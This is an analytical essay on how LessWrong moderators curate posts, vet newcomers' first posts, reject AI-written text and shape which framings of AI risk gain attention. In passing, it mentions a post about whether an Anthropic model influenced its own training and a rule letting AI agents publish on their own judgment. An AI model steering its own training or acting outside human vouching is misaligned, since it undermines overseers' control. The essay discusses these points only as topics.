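The best-known experiment on visible popularity is Salganik, Dodds and Watts's *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). The researchers invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

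Downloads were more unequal in the worlds with visible counts, and more unequal still when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The most popular song also differed between worlds. One song, which ranked 26th among the people who saw no counts, came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the researchers found that the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

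Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of a single vote. Of 101,281 new comments on a news site, they randomly upvoted some, downvoted others and left most alone. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one, and the final ratings of upvoted comments were 25% higher on average. The downvotes had no lasting effect, because later readers tended to correct them.

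Gwern ran a similar test on LessWrong itself, described in *LW anchoring experiment*. He followed the posts of eight authors who had agreed to take part. Soon after each post appeared, he used a second account to upvote or downvote it at random and added a stock comment such as "downvoted, not enough math". He recorded the karma a month later. He found a medium to large effect, but warned that the data didn't fit the distribution his analysis assumed, so there might be no effect.

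*LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* summarises the result of Gwern's early 2010s test as a difference of about 10 karma, which was not statistically significant after allowing for one hugely popular post by Scott Alexander. The sample was too small to rule out an important effect. Ten points is twice the median that kave reported for recent posts, though the site has changed a lot since the test. Gwern always combined the vote with a comment, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown which one readers were responding to. The site has since made a post's karma less prominent on desktop screens, which may have weakened any effect.

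Gwern ran another test on Hacker News after noticing that links he upvoted on its page of new submissions often reached the front page. He suspected that so few people voted on new links that one vote could decide which ones got through, so he randomly upvoted small batches of them. *Describing HN submissions; estimating manipulability* calls the effect "real & large", but his summary has "TODO" where the numbers should be. A similar effect is plausible on LessWrong, where the ranking also gives early votes a lot of influence. However, Gwern notes that most studies of early advantages on social media suggest the effects are small.

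These experiments make it plausible that a star beside a title changes what people read and how they vote, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The people choosing songs knew almost nothing else about them, while a LessWrong reader sees the author's name and can read the curation notice. Muchnik and colleagues intervened before anyone had voted, but moderators usually add a star after many readers have voted. If a star and a first vote only signal quality, the star should have less influence.

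But curation also emails the post to people who would never have seen it, so it could have a much larger effect than the 25% that Muchnik and colleagues found. The extra upvote in their study mostly changed what readers thought of a news comment they were already looking at.

The music experiment also suggests how moderators could reduce the role of luck. A song with an early lead kept gaining because each visitor could see what earlier visitors had done. A moderator who read posts without looking at their karma would interrupt that process, and might curate a good post that by chance got little karma on its first day. Looking only at posts with over 100 karma would instead reinforce the early lead. The curation notices don't show which approach is closer to what moderators do.

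### Whether curation lifts unknown authors

Moderators can do more for an unknown author than for a famous one. If the physics student's post has 12 karma and few people have seen it, an email could multiply its readership many times. Yudkowsky's most popular post of 2026 had 700 karma by late May, and most people on the mailing list who wanted to read it had probably already done so, so a star would add much less to its audience.

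Moderators sometimes use curation to correct for the votes. One moderator curated a review of research that a user had written as an answer to a question, and explained that karma alone didn't give people enough reason to write such reviews. The team wanted this kind of deliberate judgment from moderators when it introduced curation. But the decision was meant to encourage a neglected kind of work, and an established author could benefit from that as easily as a new one.

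Two of Raemon's 2025 notices make clear whose work he was promoting, and both authors were already known. One notice was for *AI 2027*, whose lead author, Kokotajlo, is 16th in the karma ranking. The other was for the post on trusting researchers' strategic opinions, by an author the notice calls Neel, who probably wouldn't have used himself as the example if nobody had heard of him. Two posts are too few to show how often moderators choose new authors.

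Nobody seems to have published the share of curated authors who are new to LessWrong, but an outsider could work it out from the site's full list of curated posts. An author could count as new if their first LessWrong post appeared less than a year before the curated one. If 20% of authors in a year of curated posts were new, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

The count would also need a comparison. Posts with similar karma are the better comparison for judging whether moderators correct the votes, and all frontpage posts are better for judging how hard it is for a newcomer to get noticed at all. If new authors wrote 20% of curated posts, 10% of posts with similar karma, and 40% of all frontpage posts, moderators would be choosing them twice as often as the votes would suggest, but their share of curated posts would still be half their share of frontpage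 posts.

An author who is new to the site may already be known elsewhere, so one would also have to check whether they already had a popular blog or a position at a well-known laboratory. Otherwise, a famous researcher's first LessWrong post would look like a discovery by the moderators.

### Whether the extra attention is deserved

If established authors get more than their share of curation, they might still deserve it, since people who have written many good posts are likely to write another. To check this, one could take pairs of posts with similar karma, one curated and one not, remove the names, scores and stars, and ask specialists which post was better. If the specialists preferred the curated posts by established authors no more often than chance, those authors were probably getting attention for who they were.

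Alejandro Botas, who worked on the same project as Brooks, tried to measure quality by having an LLM grade about a quarter of the Effective Altruism Forum's posts since 2024 from 1 to 10 on qualities such as reasoning and use of evidence. The LLM also estimated how famous each author was. Fame correlated slightly more with the quality grades than with measures of how well a post attracts attention, such as how clickable its title is. This is some evidence that well-known authors on that site deserve their readers.

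The evidence is weak, however, because Botas judged the graders mainly by how well their grades matched karma, and he thought some texts probably gave away information about their authors. If famous authors get more karma just for being famous, a grader that predicts karma well may have learned to reward whatever famous authors have in common. Botas recognised that having philosophers grade the same posts would be better.

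When moderators choose among posts of similar quality, some authors get more attention than others who deserve it equally. The posts ranked 24th to 29th on LessWrong's 2026 list scored between 284 and 289, and three ordinary upvotes from long-standing users could have reversed the order of the first and last. If moderators curated one of those six, its author could gain thousands more readers than the other five, whose work voters liked just as much. Choosing among such posts more or less at random would spread this advantage widely over the years, whereas breaking ties in favour of names the moderators recognised would keep giving it to the same people.

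## Which newcomers and texts are turned away

Moderators must approve a newcomer's first post before it can be curated. For a newcomer, this approval matters more than curation, because a rejected first post gets no votes and appears in none of the lists that most readers browse. Moderators have made this check stricter since 2023, and since 2025 much of the work has been rejecting LLM-written text.

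### The first post as an admissions essay

In early 2023 LessWrong had an influx of new users who mostly wanted to discuss AI and hadn't absorbed the site's standards of argument. By early April the team had announced heavier moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. New users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and users would need a little karma before they could vote.

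In a comment under the announcement, a moderator called a first post "something like an admissions-essay" and said its first three sentences or so should make clear who the post is for and what its main point is, and hint at the strongest evidence if possible. Moderators were handling many first posts a day and had little time for each, so fiction and long manifestos were likely to be rejected. Their writers could try again after gaining some trust with a few short, clear posts.

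Posts about AI had to meet a higher standard because there were so many. The moderator advised people whose AI posts fell short to read for about 16 hours, spend another four thinking about one sub-question they couldn't answer, and then write up the result. The moderator was content to lose people who had confused views and wouldn't put in those 20 hours. Requests for help with depression or a mysterious illness also faced extra scrutiny. The moderator felt bad about this, but thought that having too many such requests had warped the community in the past.

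The hypothetical physics student has probably done her 20 hours after a year of reading, but the moderator can't see that. If she opens with 800 words on the history of training methods, she could fail for reasons unrelated to whether her argument is right. The moderator suspected that most people who rambled in a first post couldn't write any other way. That is plausible, but a moderator who looks only briefly can't reliably tell a muddled argument from a difficult one, so posts that need a long build-up are most at risk.

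The team also discussed limiting users by default to one comment a day and one post a week, a gentler method that one moderator suggested in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. This would have capped the harm a poor contributor could do without anyone having to judge a text before readers saw it, but it would have done little about many newcomers each posting once.

### The Rejected Content section

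By early May 2023 the team had started to publish the content it rejected, for reasons given in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Approving weak posts and leaving them to the voters would waste many people's time and clutter lists and search results, but blocking them would rely entirely on the judgment of moderators, who often disagreed. The announcement's writer also disliked filtering posts out of sight.

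As a compromise, the moderators keep a rejected text off the main site but list it in a public log, usually with a reason. They handle literal spam separately. Anyone can look through the log for good posts that moderators rejected by mistake. People who disagree with a decision can message the team, raise it in an open thread or write a post about it. The team promised to listen but did not guarantee that it would change its mind.

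Moderators choose from a list of standard rejection reasons, each of which sends the author a longer explanation, and they often add a note of their own. In 2023 the reasons included basic or low-quality AI content, ignoring earlier discussion, muddled reasoning and an unclear introduction. The Alignment Forum promises only a single sentence. Some of the explanations on the list are vague. In the one for missing "rationality basics", moderators acknowledge that this is sometimes hard to judge and describe their verdict as a feeling.

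The team argued that newcomers should now be less afraid to post, since the worst outcome was some quick feedback instead of many downvotes. But rejected posts stay public and are marked as rejected, which some people might find worse.

One early reader went through the list and came away with more respect for the moderators. He found a post in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky, and someone who heard voices at night. He was less sure about fiction and beginners' questions, which he thought would be fine once a month but not every day. One moderator had thought fiction from a new user was too hard to evaluate, while another had been more open to it.

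### How many posts arrive

The moderators' published figures are mostly offhand remarks, and they count different things.

| Date of the figure | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Posts of the "emergent AI" kind, from a colleague's table | About 8 a day, up from under 1 |
| July 2025 | New users describing an "emergent" AI, from a moderator's impression | 10 to 20 a day |
| July 2025 | New users awaiting a decision each morning | About 30, sometimes 60 |
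| December 2025 | Posts evidently written by AI | About 12 a day |
| March 2026 | Posts of the "emergent AI" kind | Far fewer, no number given |

The users in the first two rows believed that they had discovered a self-aware or "recursive" process while talking to a chatbot. The moderator said their evidence was usually that they had prompted an LLM into acting like an AI that had woken up. He also thought the team was rejecting more than three-quarters of the 30 or so new users each morning for AI-written text. That would be over 22 a day, nearly three times the average in his colleague's table. He noticed the mismatch and thought he might be combining several kinds of user, or remembering days when the team had let the queue build up. The figures show a steep rise, but they aren't reliable enough to measure how steep.

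Chatbots may have caused part of the rise in submissions. One user spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to publish this kind of material, and every one suggested LessWrong. The number of submissions is therefore a poor measure of how many people have become interested in alignment.

In December 2025 a moderator said the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting AI-written posts. He listed 12 from the previous 12 hours and invited a critic to read them. For 12 posts, that works out to between 25 and 75 seconds each. A minute is very little time to assess a post that reports an experiment, though it is plenty for a chatbot's account of its own awakening.

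By March 2026 the moderators were seeing more experiments from newcomers. These newcomers described months of work with ChatGPT on the internals of models, in language that sounded plausible at a glance, and often added that they weren't experts. One moderator found these posts annoying to judge, and the team had disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate. He expected the problem to get worse within a year. Later in 2026 he described another kind of newcomer, who said that Claude had asked for help reaching its creators. Two had turned up in one week. No newer daily total seems to be public.

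Around the beginning of March 2026, a critic of the rules counted the reasons in the rejection log and found that moderators had manually rejected about 12 posts for AI writing in six months. Software accounted for the vast majority of such rejections. This is compatible with the December remark if moderators mostly glance at posts that software has already flagged. The count also means that the software's accuracy matters at least as much as the moderators' care.

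### The rules on AI-written text

Before the team adopted a rule on AI text, Gwern proposed one in his *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*. He argued that people could post AI text as a labelled sample, but otherwise had to improve it first. He reasoned that a comment should never take much less effort to write than its readers spend reading it. Readers have their own chatbots, so they gain nothing from somebody else's unchecked output.

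Similarly, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, published on 24 March 2025, allowed authors to use an LLM as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They were to spend at least one minute per 50 words and avoid an AI assistant's typical style. The LessWrong team later added a note, absent in April 2025, that first-time writers may not use any AI text.

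In practice, the condition about style was close to a ban. The team acknowledged this in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, and said it had enforced the ban fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. It replaced the condition with compulsory labels.

| | From March 2025 | From March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI text in the body of a post | Allowed after substantial human work, if it didn't sound like an AI | Only in a labelled block or a collapsible section |
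| Light editing by an LLM | Allowed if the author vouched for the result | Allowed, with no label |
| Facts and arguments found with an LLM's help | Allowed if the author had verified and understood them | Allowed, with no label |
| Automatic rejection by the AI detector | New users' posts | Approved users' posts too, at a lower threshold |

The new definition of AI text covers anything an LLM wrote and a person then edited, and anything a person wrote and an LLM then substantially revised. Code is exempt. The automatic check ignores text inside the labelled blocks, so an approved user can publish a post made up mostly of these blocks. The team discouraged this and warned that a new user who tried it would probably be rejected.

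The new policy's written rules are more permissive than the old ones, as Habryka said, because authors can now include long passages of AI text if they label them. But a detector that used to apply only to newcomers now also applies to established authors, including any who had been quietly ignoring the old rules.

The 2025 rules also cover AI agents, and the team left that part unchanged. An agent normally needs a human collaborator who vouches for the text. It may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and has carefully concluded that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely.

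### Why it matters who wrote the words

The team's main argument comes from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay the moderators curated. The essay argues that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words, and that LLM text, as of 2025, doesn't have that thinking behind it. It concludes that LLM text can't do the job human text does in communication, so people shouldn't share it as if someone had written it.

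The second step is the most disputed, and the moderators don't rely on it. It is enough for them that someone or something other than the author wrote the sentence. Suppose a post includes the claim that a training method "almost certainly" fails, and a reader asks why the author is so confident. If an LLM chose "almost certainly" and the author didn't notice, the author may not be that confident. The reader may then have a false idea of what the author believes, even if every factual claim in the post is correct. The moderators compared this to plagiarism, which also misleads readers about whose thinking they are seeing.

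Raemon thought authors implicitly vouch that each statement is interesting and worth adding to a broader conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion. He was more worried than his colleagues that AI text would corrode the site's culture. A commenter added that writing something oneself is evidence of effort, and that LLMs largely remove this evidence.

The argument from testimony is strongest for sentences that a reader can't check, such as "I was surprised by this result". It is much weaker for a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on who typed it. The argument from effort applies to both, because someone has to read the proof to find out whether it is valid. Effort is therefore the better reason for being strict with unknown authors, and testimony is the better reason for asking everyone to use labels.

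Neither argument addresses factual mistakes. One reader said they cared far more about knowing whether an LLM had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the words. Commenters brought up a curated post about solar storms that had drawn objections over its use of LLMs for research. A moderator at first said that people had talked themselves into seeing major errors, but he became unsure whether he still endorsed the curation after learning that an expert had reportedly called the plasma physics mostly wrong. The 2026 rules wouldn't have required a label on such a post if a person had written the prose.

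### Neel Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher with several widely read LessWrong posts, objected that the rules treated very different kinds of AI help alike. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits what comes out. As he read the definition, he would have had to put four of his popular posts entirely in blocks he expected readers to skip. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

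Nanda suggested letting authors choose a tag from a scale of AI involvement. Habryka replied that a tag saying "50% AI-written" wouldn't help, because readers still couldn't tell which of the reported experiences and doubts were real. Nanda then offered a statement that he stood by the piece as much as if he had written it himself. The moderators replied that they didn't trust people to judge this correctly, because many new users made the same declaration above text that was substantially slop (careless AI output), and even some authors with high karma got it wrong.

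The two sides disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka said that he hadn't had dictation in mind, and that a lightly edited transcript needed no label. Another moderator said that the four posts looked fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of them. When Nanda proposed changing the wording to "text written or dictated by a human", Habryka thought it sounded reasonable.

Nanda was right about the wording, since the published definition did seem to cover his method. But the exchange also exposed a reliance on moderators' judgment that rewording won't fix. Habryka had reassured him partly by saying that his posts didn't sound like slop, and another user concluded that the real rule was the detector plus a moderator's sense of how a post sounds. Nanda could settle his case in an afternoon because the moderators knew his work. Anyone can ask the team for permission before publishing,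 but a first-time writer who dictates the same way also faces the separate ban on AI text in first submissions and a moderator who has never heard of her.

Habryka designed the blocks that label AI text to be unobtrusive, with little more than a different font, so that authors wouldn't avoid using them. Many readers didn't notice them, and one nearly complained that the announcement had broken its own rule. Raemon wanted AI text to look like a quotation. A more obvious label would inform readers better but would also give authors more reason not to disclose AI text.

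The Effective Altruism Forum has since tried something close to Nanda's scale. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed uses that didn't need disclosing, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had substantially edited it. In July 2026 its moderators switched to automatic labels, which range from no label to almost entirely AI-written. Its experience with disclosure supports the LessWrong moderators' distrust of self-reports. The labels show that a forum can use a detector to inform readers instead of rejecting posts, although the EA Forum is generally more willing than LessWrong to let voters deal with weak material.

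### Whether useful automated research would be shut out

Another critic accepted that most AI-written submissions were poor but thought the rules would drive away the best ones. Someone who spent weeks guiding an LLM through alignment research would have to produce good work and then persuade people to read it despite the label. The critic thought good work should be enough. The two tasks take different skills, and the people best at directing LLMs may not be the ones LessWrong already trusts. The critic proposed a kind of credit account for trusted users, which they could lose if they repeatedly posted rubbish.

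A moderator replied that the rules restrict prose and not research. He assumed that LLMs had done much of the work behind a recent empirical post by Ryan Greenblatt, and did not object. He didn't think the models of early 2026 could do alignment research unaided, at least not so cheaply that having a human expert check and write up the result would be a burden. He thought it over 80% likely that AI companies would produce such research first, and that the site would then have to rethink much more than its posting rules.

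The reply works for anyone who can write up their own results. It works less well for newcomers, who lack the reputation an expert can rely on to get automated work read. It also depends on a judgment about particular models, so it will need rechecking far more often than the argument from testimony. The critic thought that even if only one AI-written post in ten was any good, showing some of them might be worthwhile for what people on the site would learn.

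LessWrong does not seem to have changed its rules again. In August 2026 the team's 2025 policy page still directed readers to the rules from March. The moderators were considering more specific labels, such as one that shows the prompt an author used, but they worried that a more complicated system would confuse people.

### What is probably lost

Complaints from rejected or worried newcomers suggest who might be wrongly turned away. *A Constructive Newcomer's Reflection on LessWrong's AI-Writing Policy*, by someone who had submitted a first post about the internal workings of Transformers (the neural networks behind LLMs), suggested that authors describe how they had used their tools. A non-native speaker reported that moderators had removed a comment whose grammar an LLM had checked. In *A letter to the editor*, Richard, a new member who had read the rejection notes to learn the rules,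 was surprised by how many cited suspected AI text. Richard wanted "quality control, not a purity test", and didn't mind if moderators rejected blatant cases.

These writers describe a real risk, especially for people whose English is weak and who have the most to gain from an LLM's help, but they don't show how often it happens. SocArXiv, an open archive for social science papers, has faced the same trade-off as LessWrong. Cohen (2026) explained that it wanted to keep out slop without spending too long on each paper, but also to serve independent researchers who needed guidance to meet scholarly standards.

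This rough estimate starts from the December figure of 12 rejected posts a day, or 4,380 a year. Nobody has measured what share of them are worth showing, so the shares below are invented. The 20 minutes allowed for a careful reading is also invented.

| Share of rejected posts worth showing | Good posts lost per year | Reading time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22 | 67 hours |
| 1% | 44 | 33 hours |
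| 5% | 219 | 7 hours |

Reading all 12 posts properly would take four hours a day. If only 1% were good, that would be hard to justify for a small team with other jobs. If 5% were good, finding each one would take less than a day's work, and a team of volunteers might reasonably do it. Two readers who went through the log, one in 2023 and one in 2025, mostly sided with the moderators, which suggests the share is towards the lower end. But both knew the verdicts before they started, and neither saw the harder posts that arrived in 2026.

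The critic counted 507 accepted posts on LessWrong in February 2026, a rate of roughly 6,000 a year. Even in the last row, the good posts lost would be under 4% of that number. The loss could still be serious if one of them contained an important idea that nobody else had, and a first-time author whose post is rejected may lose interest in the site.

The detector could also wrongly reject posts by established authors. If it flagged 1% of human-written posts, and nearly all of 500 posts a month were human-written, it would wrongly reject about five a month. Their authors could appeal, and most would know how. The team doesn't seem to have published its threshold or the detector's error rate on LessWrong posts.

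### How outsiders could audit the rejections

The team created the public log partly so that people could check its decisions, but nobody seems to have published a systematic audit. Browsing the log is a poor substitute, because readers who see "muddled reasoning" above a post will tend to read the post as muddled.

A better audit would draw 200 posts at random from a year of rejections, along with 100 first posts that moderators accepted in the same period. Someone not grading the posts would remove the names, scores, comments and rejection notes and shuffle the two groups together. Two outside readers who know the subject would then read each post and independently decide whether it was worth showing on LessWrong. At ten minutes per reading, this would take about 100 hours.

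The accepted posts are included to test the graders. If the graders approved 60% of the accepted posts and 2% of the rejected ones, the moderators' skim would look very good. If they approved 30% of each, either the skim would be no better than chance or the graders couldn't tell good posts from bad. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that even experts would often disagree, so a post should count as a false negative only if both graders approve it, or if they split and a third approves it.

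A sample of 200 rejected posts is enough to roughly distinguish the rows of the table. If the graders approved none of them, the true share of good posts among those rejected would probably be below about 1.5%. If they approved ten, it would probably be between 3% and 9%, or about 120 to 390 good posts a year. The sample should include extra posts rejected for uncommon reasons, with the results weighted to correct for this. Otherwise it would consist largely of obvious AI text and provide little information about cases like the student who buried her main point.

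It would be hard to hide from graders which posts an LLM had written, and those who dislike the style might mark down a good idea, as the moderators might have done. The audit could ask for two grades, one for the post as written and one for its central claim restated in a plain paragraph. If a post failed on the first and passed on the second, a clearer introduction or another ten minutes of a moderator's time might have saved it from rejection.

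## Which framings of AI risk selection favours

A framing here means a choice about which problem, vocabulary and evidence to treat as central. Moderators could judge the quality of every post accurately and still favour one framing of AI risk, because they also have opinions about what a post should discuss and what kind of support its claims need.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a lonely user's delusions. An alignment researcher might call this sycophancy, blame training that rewards answers people like, and test the explanation in a few hundred simulated conversations. A consumer campaigner might call it negligence and rely on medical records and complaints to the company. Both could be right, but the researcher's post suits LessWrong much better, and people who read only posts like it may come to think of the problem as mainly technical.

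### What early Forum users wanted to read

The team's survey of early Alignment Forum users, mentioned above, is the most direct evidence of what the Forum's first readers wanted. The team asked them to imagine seeing one post a day and say how often they would like each type of content. A score of 1 meant once a year, 4 meant every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts. *Welcome & FAQ!* gives the averages for the 34 people who answered:

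| Type of content | Average score |
|---|---|
| New theory typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning work typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal work that may be only loosely related to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
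| Ordinary forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2.2 |
| Technical ideas that clearly aren't about alignment | 2.2 |

The gap between theory and machine-learning work is too small to mean much with so few respondents. The low score for forecasting is more striking, since these readers wanted it no more often than ideas unrelated to alignment.

All the respondents were already using the Forum during its open beta, so the survey provides little evidence about what anyone else wanted. None of its eight categories covers law or the harms of existing AI systems, so it also doesn't show whether respondents wanted posts about either. Yet the team describes the Forum's scope as running from technical models of agency to "the strategic landscape", which surely includes government policy. The team still offers the results to newcomers as a guide to what members want to read.

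### The introductory reading list

*Welcome & FAQ!* also recommends four series of posts to people who are new to alignment:

| Series | Author and institution, as listed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Embedded Agency* | Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, MIRI | How to reason about an agent that is part of the world it acts on |
| *Iterated Amplification* | Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | How people could use AI assistants to train more capable systems safely |
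| *Value Learning* | Rohin Shah, DeepMind | Whether an AI system could learn what people want |
| *AGI Safety from First Principles* | Richard Ngo, formerly DeepMind | Why AGI might be dangerous |

All four are mainly about how to keep control of AI systems more capable than those that existed at the time, though their methods do cover several paradigms, as the team says. In 2019, Garrabrant, Demski and Shah were among the eight people who could promote other users' posts, so some of the writers newcomers read first also helped choose what else appeared.

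One reader who found the list in late 2021 started with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it came first, found it a confusing introduction, and didn't immediately realise there was anything important to read beyond the four series. The reader later suggested linking to a course with a much wider range of readings. Another user pointed out that Christiano's work had moved far beyond the series listed.

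The team's failure to update the list looks more like neglect than deliberate exclusion, since a team member offered to use a replacement paragraph if someone sent him one. But the list leaves out interpretability, the subject on which Habryka admitted a possible blind spot. Newcomers in 2026 still get an introduction to the field as the team saw it in 2021.

### How the frontpage criteria affect policy and present-day harms

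LessWrong's frontpage criteria exclude persuasion and news. Although the criteria don't mention any framing of AI risk, these exclusions affect some framings more than others because the framings rely on different evidence.

An argument that a future AI system would resist being switched off can reach the frontpage more easily than a report that a city's software wrongly stopped 300 people's benefits last month, because the argument doesn't depend on recent events. To get the report onto the frontpage, its author would have to add an explanation of why such systems fail, and the people who lost their benefits may end up as an example in a general argument. A call to protest, whether outside the city's offices or an AI company's, would presumably stay on the author's personal blog.

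The same criteria favour analysis over campaigning, even when the campaigning is about extinction, so they don't simply favour one side of the argument about which harms matter. Long-term risks probably still benefit, because so much of the case for worrying about them consists of analysis.

Users disagree about how much policy discussion the site has. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?* began as a complaint that LessWrong barely addressed either subject. In reply, someone classified a sample of AI posts and found that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% were possibly relevant. The original poster judged the same posts by their titles and counted only 12 to 15%. The first count included any post with a bearing on policy, while the second apparently included only posts that were mainly about it. By either count, users submit some policy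 posts, but the complaint was about what reaches the frontpage.

A commenter in the same discussion thought the problem was the site's norms. He argued that LessWrong expects people to say what is true even when it does social damage, while politics requires some deception, or at least silence about inconvenient facts. He advised anyone doing political outreach to read the site but never comment under their real name.

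The person who had started the discussion replied that honesty can work in politics. The campaign group ControlAI had emailed British members of parliament without any existing contacts, met 60 of them and persuaded 20 to sign a statement on extinction risk. That one-third success rate covers only those who agreed to meet, but it is still some evidence that honesty can work. Another user suggested a separate forum for policy, because policy specialists would be reluctant to comment on LessWrong. If so, loosening the frontpage criteria would do little to bring them in.

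Policy circles can select in the opposite direction, against open discussion of existential risk. *Best practices already exist*, a 2026 appeal for technical researchers to consider advocacy, describes about ten civil-society organisations that privately believed in existential risk from AI but signed a document that named no risks. An author who wants to discuss extinction openly may find LessWrong much less restrictive than a ministerial meeting.

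### What curated and popular posts are about

Nobody seems to have published a count of curated posts by topic, but the available data allow a rough comparison. LessWrong sorts posts by a few broad labels called core tags, such as AI, Rationality and World Modeling. According to *The Core Tags*, moderators decide which core tags each post gets, and a small percentage of posts get more than one.

| Posts | Share about AI |
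|---|---|
| All posts up to August 2026, by core tag | About 43% |
| The seven curated posts from 2025 discussed above | 3 of 7 |
| The 50 highest-scoring posts of 2026 up to 21 May | 38 to 50%, judging by titles |

The first figure comes from LessWrong's list of tags, where the AI tag accounts for 20,017 of the 46,716 uses of core tags. The true share of posts is slightly higher because some posts have two tags. The list also includes posts that aren't on the frontpage. For the last row, 19 titles are plainly about AI, and another six or so, mostly stories, might be.

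The seven curated posts are too few to give a useful estimate of the share of curated posts about AI. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

The other two rows are more informative. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) reported that no core tag covered more than 30% of posts in 2021, and AI posts then rose sharply from April 2022. AI's share of posts since then must therefore be above the all-time average of 43%. If so, AI probably makes up a smaller share of the most popular posts than of recent posts overall. Many of the year's most popular posts were about other topics, including daycare illnesses, caffeine and the decline of measles control in Canada.

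The 19 popular AI posts give some idea of which framings do well with voters. Seven are about the behaviour of existing models, such as whether one of Anthropic's models had influenced its own training. Four are about laws, election campaigns or advocacy, and another four are about AI's effects on people's skills, computer security, the economy and daily work. The remaining four fit none of these groups. No title mentions discrimination, surveillance or copyright. The closest to a present-day harm is *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, whose title is worded in terms of losing control to machines.

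Advocacy posts have done better than the frontpage criteria might suggest. LessWrong ranks Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* second for the year, with 700 points, and a campaign group's plan for preventing extinction on $50 million a year also made the top 50. The ranking doesn't show whether moderators put these posts on the frontpage, but a famous author's post could evidently do well even if it stayed on a personal blog. The physics student would find it much harder to get attention for a similar appeal.

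### Moderators' efforts to limit AI content

The growth in AI posts worried moderators, and they tried to counteract it. In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, a moderator feared that people with other things to contribute would see nothing but AI and leave. By then the team had paid to have a rationality handbook turned into a series of posts, produced a shorter introduction to Yudkowsky's Sequences, and limited its recommendations from the archives to rationality and world modeling. *LW Filter Tags* announced another part of this effort in January 2023, a boost for these two topics in the list of latest posts.

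These measures make AI a less prominent topic, but they also promote a particular way of thinking about it. The moderator argued that much online discussion of AI was confused and that alignment needed LessWrong's culture of rationality in particular. The moderator said one prominent AI researcher disagreed with that. A researcher with that view would find the site recommending its own method to newcomers more actively than before.

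A non-technical reader in a rural area had hidden the AI tag because the discussion caused severe anxiety, and was close to blocking the site altogether. Another user said he came almost entirely for the AI posts. If enough readers like the first leave and readers like the second stay, votes will increasingly favour the alarming framing even if nobody changes their mind.

### The 2025 book promotion

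In 2025 the team went beyond curation and promoted a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book argues that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. While it was available for pre-order, the team gave LessWrong's homepage a large banner and a dark theme designed around the book. Habryka had also made the book's website, as Soares mentioned in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*.

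One user was glad for people to read the book but thought promoting it on LessWrong would make its thesis look like the site's official position. He valued the site as neutral ground for discussing ideas. He also disliked advertising a commercial product there, and suspected the team had made an exception because it thought the message was urgent.

Habryka replied that the team promoted opinionated posts all the time and that he would have curated the book for its quality if it had been a post. He said the design was dark because he and a colleague had an idea that worked only in dark mode. He was sad that readers couldn't yet read the book and judge it for themselves. After complaints, he quickly added a button to turn the banner off.

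His colleagues were less sure that the promotion was ordinary. One wrote that "changing the theme is much stronger than just a spotlight or curation" and thought readers could reasonably infer that the team agreed with the book. He attributed most of the promotion to neutral enthusiasm for good writing, but thought perhaps 5 to 20% of it was extra effort made because the team endorsed the message. Another, who had worked on the banner, admitted that it somewhat weakened the site's reputation for being free of advertising, but thought the subject was important enough to justify this.

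These comments are unusually good evidence because the moderators were admitting something against their own interest. But they concern a single promotion, for the site's founder. Habryka and a colleague said they would gladly do the same for an excellent book by Robin Hanson, an economist who is sceptical of Yudkowsky's argument, but nobody has been able to test that promise. So far, the best-documented case of promotion beyond curation is one where the promoters largely agreed with the authors.

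### The outside critique

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) treat the forums as part of an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged to form this community. They examined four parts of it: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

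In their account, community-building and research reinforce each other. A student joins a discussion group, reads the forums, chooses a career in AI safety, and then produces work that shapes what companies and governments think about AI. They believe outsiders need to understand this culture before they can evaluate its claims. If their account is right, selection on LessWrong affects who enters the field as well as what existing researchers read.

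The process Ahmed and colleagues describe could operate without moderators, though. A forum with no frontpage decisions could still attract people with similar concerns and introduce them to each other. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth, including "AI ethics" researchers, who concentrate on present-day harms. A separate analysis of co-authorship found that both fields were closed, with about 83% of collaborations staying within one or the other, so insularity doesn't distinguish AI safety from its best-known critics.

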